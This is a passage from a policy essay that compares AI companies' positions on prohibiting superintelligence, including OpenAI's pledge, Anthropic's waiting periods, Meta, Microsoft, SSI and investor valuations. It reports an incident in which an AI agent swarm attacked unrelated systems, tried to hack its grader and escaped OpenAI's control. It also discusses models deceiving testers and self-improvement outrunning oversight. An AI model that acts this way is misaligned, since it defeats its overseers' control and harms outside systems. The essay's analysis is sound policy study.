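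The pledge's requirements depend on how it treats uncertainty. Suppose OpenAI's own scientists thought that a planned system had a 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping human control. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would forbid the project, because there could be no scientific consensus that it was safe. The pledge might allow it, since an executive could argue that the company was keeping its word by building the system in a way that would probably preserve human control. The second principle should settle such a case because it requires a demonstration of sufficient safeguards, but the outcome then depends on what counts as "sufficient". A one-in-ten chance of permanent loss is surely too high, but it is unclear whether one in a thousand would be acceptable.

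The post also does not specify a first limit or an inspector, and Constantin points out that it sets no penalty for a company that breaks the rules. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, commented that OpenAI had found "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

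This criticism is a little unfair, because the post is a first proposal to other companies and can leave the numbers for later. In 2023, the same company had already described an authority that could check compliance. But without a number, enforcement and penalties, the limit would be voluntary.

A limit measured relative to people also depends on which abilities are counted. Altman and Brockman would let the limit loosen as human abilities grow. If that means ability without assistance, the limit will hardly move, because people don't get much cleverer from one decade to the next. If it includes what people can do with the help of AI, each new model makes its users more capable and so raises the limit for the next model, even though the limit is meant to restrain the technology. Drafters could prevent this by measuring people without their tools.

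### Anthropic's case for slowing down without stopping

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to superintelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, he described it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Anthropic's goal could therefore be legal or criminal depending on how a prohibition defines the systems it covers. A system that beats Nobel laureates in *most* fields might not meet the statement's strict definition, which requires it to beat everyone at essentially everything. It would almost certainly fall under the Sanders bill, which covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains.

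Amodei explained why he wants to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays published in September and November 2026. The idea of a pause dates back to at least 2023, but he thinks it made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls present models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong.

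Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its own successors. The second is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual members for the good of the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

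His plan has three steps, which need not come in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as a suitable evaluator, and compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
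2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei describes pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

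In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

These three reasons are reasons not to want a stop, or not to want one that leaves out China, but none of them shows that a stop is infeasible. A treaty that China signed and inspectors could verify would address the concern about authoritarian states, so that concern is a stronger objection to a unilateral stop than to a joint one.

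The benefits of AI matter a great deal to Amodei, who started out as a biologist. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to make it possible to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to deaths. But his argument is against stopping AI development in general. A limit aimed only at superintelligence would let Anthropic keep building better tools for biologists. To argue against that narrower limit on the same grounds, he would have to show that the cures require AI that exceeds it.

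The belief that safe AI is possible matters most, because Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief but has not promised to stop if the danger is high. According to RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at about 15 to 25 per cent. Someone who holds that view can sincerely believe that safe AI is possible, and even likely, while expecting a fair chance of catastrophe.

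Amodei would reply that the danger isn't fixed. He says careful choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems. The dispute is over whether the same care would contain a machine cleverer than the people taking that care, and experience with present systems can't settle it.

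Anthropic also has a strategic reason to stay at the frontier, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which induces its rivals to run both races.

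Anthropic's strategy of influencing how others build superintelligence makes sense only if the race to build it will happen anyway. Under an enforced prohibition, Anthropic would lose that influence but would not need it, because nobody would be building superintelligence.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

The November essay outlines five principles for legislation. The first would require companies to assess risks, including problems with alignment, monitoring and security, each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and the third would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators.

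The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a range. At the harmless end, companies have for years used AI to make chip calculations more efficient or to write code that filters training data. At the other end, an AI system would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

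He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between the two ends. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his comparison of the waiting period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction from growing out of control.

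The fifth principle, pacing the frontier, comes closest to a prohibition. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes it as including "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Amodei would let the government block a company's internal training as well as its public releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He asks for a well-defined procedure, so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions.

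These are serious demands for a company to make of its own regulator. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Few industries ask for that. A business that only wanted to escape regulation would more likely ask for a weak federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits.

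In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted two measures of its own. Under one, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using the model for research on more capable successors. As Amodei words the rule, the company could presumably sell the model during those two weeks.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't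 easily check this, although the embedded evaluators might be able to.

### How much time the delays would buy

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the shorter of the two waiting periods as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic from investors and competitors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's September essay to advising a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the sequel, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

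Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, backs this up with a sum. Suppose that once AI systems start building their own successors, it takes six more generations of Anthropic's models before the company can no longer stop them. Suppose too that the company makes no progress at all during each wait. Then the waits add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days,

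or less than three months. Häggström regards both assumptions as generous to Anthropic. There may be fewer than six generations, and researchers will hardly sit idle for two weeks. Amodei could also, he points out, give up the project altogether.

The same sum gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 for a 90-day wait, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. But more detailed estimates are much lower. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how quickly AI might take over AI research. Gould and Bostock ran its latest forecasting model for both waits. The delays were shorter than in Häggström's sum because research continues during each wait, using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

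| Length of each wait | Häggström's sum, six generations | Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay until superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 84 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

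Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread, and they assume that the waits apply to every improvement in an AI model. Gould and Bostock used his group's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm his. But the reason for the low numbers doesn't depend on the details of that model: a company that has to wait two weeks to use its best tool will use its second-best in the meantime.

The postponed training run looks even less significant on this measure. Lifland's model suggests that postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Research on better methods continues in the meantime, so the run uses better methods when it starts.

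Amodei's essay suggests a reply. He presents the 14 days as an experiment and "a first small step", and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a new model before it starts work on its successor. Two weeks might be enough to catch a model that lies to its testers or sabotages its overseers' work, even if the wait hardly changes when superintelligence arrives. The wait is also only one of five principles, and the power to block a training run could cause a far longer delay.

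The reply answers the charge that the 14 days are pointless. Lifland, who wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, calls the commitment "non-negligible" and useful as practice. But the reply doesn't show that the waiting period would gain the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day version gains about four months. A crude straight-line extrapolation from their two results suggests that each wait would have to last about six months to gain one year and about a year to gain two. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait "substantially" could require waits that long, but Amodei's opening figure is much lower.

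Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety research needs. Amodei talks of one or two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and doubts that anyone is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence. If Lifland is right, Amodei's plan would not allow enough time even if it were carried out perfectly.

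### If nobody ever shows that superintelligence is safe

Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the prohibition would continue. OpenAI's second principle, taken literally, has a similar effect, because nobody may pass the next threshold without a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. In the pledge, Altman and Brockman also say they would accept never building superintelligence.

The halt might come late, though. The first principle limits how far superintelligence may exceed people, so the first limit could be above human level. Development would then stop only after a superintelligence was running, the outcome the campaigners want to prevent. The limit might also rise without any progress on safety, since Altman and Brockman don't make clear whether growth in human abilities alone would loosen it. Until somebody names an enforcer, OpenAI would judge whether its own safeguards were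 sufficient, while rivals were close behind and it said it believed it must keep building smarter AI.

Anthropic's waiting period would only delay a model's use for research. After 14 days the company may use the model even if nobody has learnt anything reassuring about it. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could keep extending the wait, and under the fifth principle the government could block a model that had passed a threshold without better safeguards. A strict regulator could use those powers to ban more capable systems indefinitely, while a lenient one could approve every model. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing such risks is still so poor.

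Without such a law, there is only Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Decades of failing to prove superintelligence safe would not necessarily lead Anthropic to stop, because failing to prove something safe does not prove it dangerous. The campaigners would keep the ban in the face of that uncertainty, while Anthropic could see it as a reason to keep trying. The postponed training run is a small test of how the company handles such uncertainty. Anthropic will judge its own progress on safety and security, and Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

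## Why Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence say superintelligence should be built

Altman's worry that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence is one of several arguments at OpenAI, but it is the main one at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks the greatest danger is that gatekeepers will control access to superintelligence, and he wants to avoid this by building it and giving it to everybody. Microsoft wants to build a restricted kind of superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, a small company with no products, was founded only to build superintelligence.

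### Meta's argument about gatekeepers

Over much of the first half of 2025, Meta put several billion dollars into recruiting prominent researchers and executives for a new superintelligence team, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'*. The team became Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg explained the team's purpose in a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that would know them well and help them do whatever they wanted, often through a pair of glasses. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals who want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Goldman (2025), in *Mark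 Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming compared with the spending.

A year later, Zuckerberg published a fuller argument, with a short version in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 July 2026 and a long one, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. He wrote in the newspaper that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026)). Campaigners for a prohibition are trying to reopen the question of whether it will exist, which he treats as settled.

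Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers aligned it. He also thinks that powerful people and institutions have mostly behaved well because others were strong enough to check them. He therefore wants a great many superintelligent agents, each working for its own user, and several labs whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a leading lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

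He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, he says, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. He makes the same argument about hacking. A lone owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

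A trial suits this argument unusually well because two sides compete before a judge and equally capable lawyers offset each other, but epidemics don't work that way. If a million people each had a superintelligent biologist and one person wanted to release a disease, the other 999,999 might not find out until people fell ill. Zuckerberg partly allows for this by saying that defenders should always have more power and resources than attackers, which would give police and armies more computing than ordinary citizens and sometimes better models. He also points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and says that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". That is sensible for harms that start small, but with a contagious disease, the first harmful case could be a catastrophe.

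Equal access also does not mean equal power. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to run an auction for those who want more computing. Zuckerberg expects the auction to give everyone the lowest possible price, but it would still give the most computing to those who pay the most. A landlord who buys a thousand times as much computing as his tenant would get better legal help from the same model, which is the kind of imbalance that superintelligence was supposed to correct.

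Meta would also own many of the data centres and write the rules of the auction, so it would be a gatekeeper itself. Zuckerberg's answer is open source, by which he means models that anyone can download and run without Meta's permission. But in 2025 he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in 2026 he promised that it would soon resume releasing "some" open models.

### Self-improvement and the balance of power

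Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious difficulty. He thinks that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't devote a substantial amount of computing to this will fall behind. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. Suppose that one system did so while everyone else's AI stayed as efficient as before. If *s* is the system's share of the world's computing, it would match all the others put together when

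100 × *s* = 1 − *s*, so *s* = 1/101,

or just under 1 per cent. Such a system could become the single superintelligence that he fears.

His solution is for Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still using "the significant majority" for people's own goals. But on his own figures a majority is not enough. If self-improving AI had 10 per cent of the computing and was 100 times as efficient as the AI using the other 90 per cent, it would have about 11 times as much effective computing. People would keep the advantage only if their own agents quickly received every improvement. To ensure that, somebody would have to control a self-improving system that may be cleverer than its owners and make it hand over its discoveries, which the balance of power was meant to make unnecessary.

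Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI is by definition "directing and advancing its own goals", but he doesn't think this is harmful in itself, as long as people keep the balance of power. He says labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. Wang, who runs his superintelligence lab, sounded more worried in November when he wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. The two may agree, since Zuckerberg could say that the balance of power is the constraint. Human control would then depend heavily on a balance that a single breakthrough in efficiency could upset.

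He also argues that wide use would prove agents safe, because people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it serves their interests. If billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, he says, the labs must have solved alignment, at least to individuals.

Wide use shows at most that agents behave well on tasks their users can check, and a superintelligent agent would be better than any earlier product at seeming trustworthy. Having many agents also doesn't guarantee that they will keep one another in check. The 1,000 or more agents that escaped OpenAI's control worked together to evade its restrictions. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that they all came from one company, and that this is why he wants several labs with different values, but nobody has tested whether agents from rival labs would behave differently.

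### Why a prohibition looks to him like the wrong remedy

In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said he fears centralisation more than any of the particular dangers that others discuss. He thinks restrictions on what AI can do for individuals lead to centralisation, especially if other countries restrict less. He also argues that American labs lead by so little that slowing their releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. But he allows that taking longer to deal with new risks might be safer if the American lead grew to more than a few months.

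For someone who fears concentrated power, a prohibition that failed would be about the worst policy available. If the United States obeyed it and China did not, or if governments exempted their own laboratories, the only superintelligence would belong to China or to those governments. Campaigners who share his fear have to take enforcement at least as seriously as he does.

An effective prohibition would address both this fear and Altman's. Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has a superintelligent lawyer with a world where everybody does, but he leaves out today's world, where nobody has one. The choice between spreading superintelligence and forbidding it therefore depends on whether governments could enforce a ban and whether millions of superintelligent agents would restrain one another.

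A limit aimed only at superintelligence would also allow most of the products he promises. His agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. At eight, she can already code her ideas and make videos. None of this needs a machine that outperforms all humans at essentially everything, though the cures and inventions he promises might.

Some of Zuckerberg's opponents do want wider restrictions. Aguirre replied to the manifesto in Fortune (2026), calling Meta's path "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asking governments for a pause on "advanced AI development". Such a pause could stop Meta's next model as well as its superintelligence, so Zuckerberg has some reason to treat calls for a ban as a threat to his products.

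Meta has adopted one safeguard against its own power. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg controls the company, so he can presumably replace directors who displease him. The arrangement also covers only releases, although he considers a powerful model that a lab keeps for itself more dangerous than one it releases. His proposal that labs share partly trained models with the government would help, since officials would at least know which models labs were developing.

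Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a related case for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that he published it on 24 July 2026 and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support. He argues that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Open models also give more people a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. A limit aimed only at superintelligence would leave weaker open models legal, so his argument doesn't require building superintelligence. However, open models make such a limit harder to enforce, since anyone who downloads one could keep training it.

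### Microsoft's restricted superintelligence

Until 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited its training compute by capping the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the restriction "a big limitation". The cap presumably protected OpenAI from a partner that could become a rival. Microsoft kept selling AI products, many of them based on OpenAI's models, which shows that a company can do business under a cap if another company is training the large models, but is weaker evidence about a cap that applies to everyone.

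After the two companies renegotiated, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Microsoft AI's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other leading researchers would shift their focus to it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman describes the team's goal as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He says Microsoft is not building an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", or a machine designed to beat all humans at all tasks. In Project Syndicate's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he also rules out a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself".

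Suleyman's reasons are close to the campaigners'. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee that a continually self-improving system is safe. He adds that people would have to contain and align it constantly and forever, and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. The *Statement on Superintelligence* says that nobody should build such a system yet, but Suleyman concludes that Microsoft should build something safer, which he still calls superintelligence.

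His three examples are a companion for everyone, plentiful clean energy and "medical superintelligence". The medical work is the furthest along. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program that coordinates AI models, scored 85 per cent on diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors scored about 20 per cent at best and ordered more expensive tests. The journal's cases are exceptionally hard, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would perform on ordinary patients, but it shows how far a system can exceed experts at one task.

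A prohibition with the statement's strict definition would not cover a machine that diagnosed illness better than every doctor but could do little else. The Sanders bill's main definition wouldn't cover it either, because medicine is only one domain. But the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits such as the ability to help design biological weapons, and a program that could invent drugs might well have that ability. The companion is harder to classify because it would need broad abilities to help people with learning and daily life, but it wouldn't have to exceed the best humans in all of them.

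A ceiling on training compute would have yet another effect on Microsoft, which would depend on how the company builds its systems. If the doctor, the energy researcher and the companion were all versions of one general model trained with 10²⁸ operations, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would forbid that model, even if Microsoft sold it only for harmless purposes. If each was a separate specialized model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the ceiling would permit them all. Microsoft could then connect them through a program like MAI-DxO. A large enough combination might outperform people at essentially everything even if no single model did, in which case Microsoft would have built the kind of system Suleyman says it won't build.

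If Suleyman means what he says, Microsoft would lose little from a limit aimed only at superintelligence. He complains of a "collective action problem", in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than his own. Microsoft might even gain from a ban on those less safe kinds, since it would remove his rivals' advantage. He asks for coordination between companies and governments, but not for a ban. His wording would also allow Microsoft to build some systems that are not domain-specific, since he says only that its systems will "tend towards" the domain-specific.

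### Safe Superintelligence's single product

A ban on superintelligence would leave Meta with its social networks and Microsoft with its software. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no other business. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever said at the time that he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, and that SSI would sell nothing along the way. Both remarks appear in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

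SSI's founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024) and argued that their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. This makes some sense, because a company without customers has no reason to rush out a product before a competitor does. But it still needs investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and employed more than 50 people by late August 2026. It had about 20 employees in early 2025.

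Globes also reported, without naming its sources, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Nvidia had invested in SSI in July. Globes put the investment at about $5 billion, though neither company has disclosed the figure, and said Nvidia would probably recover the money through chip sales. Nvidia (2026) announced that the two companies would also work together on Nvidia's current and future technology. Although SSI may have no customers, it depends on a supplier that profits when AI developers use more computing.

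SSI has not yet released a product. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said in August that its first model was about to appear, but no public release is known since then. That month, FutureSearch estimated an 8 per cent chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42 per cent chance that it would still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

Sutskever has become less committed to working in private. In a November 2025 interview, he still described a straight shot as the plan but said it might change. Ojha reports in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* that Sutskever now favours exposing the public to AI gradually, because people can't imagine systems so far outside their experience. He expects competitors to collaborate and governments to intervene once AI begins to feel powerful. His argument for gradual exposure is close to OpenAI's case for iterative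 deployment, and following it would give SSI something to sell before it reached superintelligence.

SSI is the clearest example of what a company would lose under a limit aimed only at superintelligence. OpenAI could comply and keep ChatGPT, but SSI would have to give up its one product, however safe it expected that product to be. It could release weaker models instead, but it would be entering late into a market it was founded to avoid.

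It could also try to become a laboratory that only researches safety. A ban would permit this as long as the researchers studied systems below the limit, but the lab could not train a superintelligence to test its methods, even in a sealed building with no plan to release it. It would also need new funders, possibly governments or charities, because investors who paid for a share of a superintelligence would have little reason to fund research that might never lead to one.

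SSI currently works on capabilities as well as safety. Its founders treat the two "in tandem" and plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A ceiling on training compute alone would let them continue both on smaller models. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better algorithms, so it would probably stop much of SSI's capabilities work.

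A compute ceiling might not stop SSI from reaching its goal. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow, in which progress depends more on new ideas. If he is right, a small lab with a good enough idea might build superintelligence without exceeding the ceiling. His company still wants far more computing. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that when Nvidia invested, SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing within a year. That increase should make a breakthrough easier for inspectors to notice.

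Globes reported a rumour that SSI's model updates its own parameters as it reads, whereas most present models keep theirs fixed after training. The evidence is thin, but if the rumour is true, it raises a further problem, because such a model would never finish training. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁶ operations before release and the model then kept learning from its users, months later the total could pass a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, with no new training run to inspect.

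### The companies' stated aims

The companies' safety conditions often apply to releasing AI systems, whereas the proposed prohibition would apply to building superintelligence. Meta's directors will review releases. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without "robust methods to align and control them", according to Outlook Business. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding.

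| Company | Term it uses | Is superintelligence a declared goal? | Stated condition for stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence | Yes | It would give up superintelligence if building it surrendered humanity's control over its future |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Not under that name, though its goal comes close | It would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible |
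| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Yes | The 2026 manifesto promises only to "adjust"; an older policy promised to stop developing systems that were too dangerous |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Yes, in a restricted form | None in the 2025 launch post |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | Yes, its only goal | None explicit, but safety must always stay ahead of capabilities |
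| Google DeepMind | AGI | Its declared goal is AGI | Hassabis would favour a pause or slowdown if others joined in |

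## How much of the investment in AI depends on superintelligence

The cost of a ban on superintelligence is harder to estimate for shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic than for those of Safe Superintelligence, because the two larger companies sell popular products and also want to build something far more capable. A limit aimed only at superintelligence would cost their shareholders little if they have paid mostly for the products, but it could wipe out a large part of their investment if they have paid mostly for a chance at superintelligence.

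### What investors are paying for

An investment thesis is an investor's reasons for expecting a company to be worth its price. The simplest is that AI companies sell tools and agents that customers want, and that sales will keep growing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made this argument after a report that the company had missed some of its own revenue and user targets. She said OpenAI was seeing a "vertical wall of demand" for its products, according to Fortune (2026). Altman had called OpenAI a superintelligence research company before anything else, but Friar defended its growth by pointing to customer demand.

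Amodei made a similar point in a December 2025 interview, saying he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because a data centre is a cost (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's accounts support this thesis. The company published them in October 2026 in its prospectus, which companies must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. Revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), and about 83 per cent of 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage. These customers are buying what the models can do now, and many could presumably leave if a better or cheaper model appeared.

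Anthropic's customers have mostly spent more so far. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, was mildly shocked that the company had also spent over $3 billion on marketing in six months. That looks like the behavior of a company trying to sell software, but a company serious about superintelligence would also need the customers' money.

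Other investors may be paying for a small chance of a very large return. Suppose someone buys shares in a company valued at $50 billion that would be worth $5 trillion if it built superintelligence. A 1 per cent chance of success would justify the price, before allowing for the years of waiting. Safe Superintelligence needs investors who think roughly like this, because it was founded only to build superintelligence and has no sales.

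Masayoshi Son, whose Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for artificial superintelligence within ten years. A platform provider could earn money from whichever company succeeded, so Son is betting partly on superintelligence and partly on what companies would need to build and run it.

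Suppliers of chips and data centres expect AI companies to need enormous amounts of computing whatever they end up building. Anthropic alone has agreed to spend about $121 billion with Google's cloud business, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by the end of 2029, about $110 billion with Amazon and about $45 billion with Microsoft. Those suppliers charge for the computing whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence follows the same logic if, as Globes expects, Nvidia recovers the money through chip sales.

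The suppliers' thesis still depends on their customers being able to pay. If Anthropic's sales stalled, it might not be able to honour its contracts with Google and SpaceX. Some of the money also circulates between Anthropic and its suppliers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that SpaceX and Microsoft are among the small number of customers on which Anthropic relies for a large part of its revenue.

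### Why the price doesn't settle it

A simple model shows why nobody can read these motives off a share price. Let A be a company's value if it never builds superintelligence, B its value if it does, and p the probability that it does. An investor who cares only about the average outcome would pay

price = (1 − p) × A + p × B.

An effective ban removes the chance of B. If it changes nothing else, the company is then worth A. Here are three imaginary companies, with invented figures:

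| Imaginary company | A | B | p | Price | Loss under a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large bet on superintelligence | $0.8 trillion | $5 trillion | 15% | $1.43 trillion | About 44% |
| Mainly a software business | $1.3 trillion | $5 trillion | 2% | $1.37 trillion | About 5% |
| No products | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 3% | $31 billion | About 97% |

For the company with the large bet, the products contribute 0.85 × 0.8 = $0.68 trillion to the price and superintelligence contributes 0.15 × 5 = $0.75 trillion, for a total of $1.43 trillion. A ban would leave the company worth $0.8 trillion, so its shareholders would lose $0.63 trillion. For the software business, superintelligence contributes only $0.1 trillion, a loss that shareholders would hardly notice on a bad day in the stock market.

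These two companies are worth almost the same amount, so a valuation of about $1.4 trillion isn't enough to tell whether a ban would cost shareholders a twentieth of their money or nearly half. That depends on A and p, and investors disagree about both. An investor who expects great things from coding agents and one who expects superintelligence by 2030 can buy the same share at the same price.

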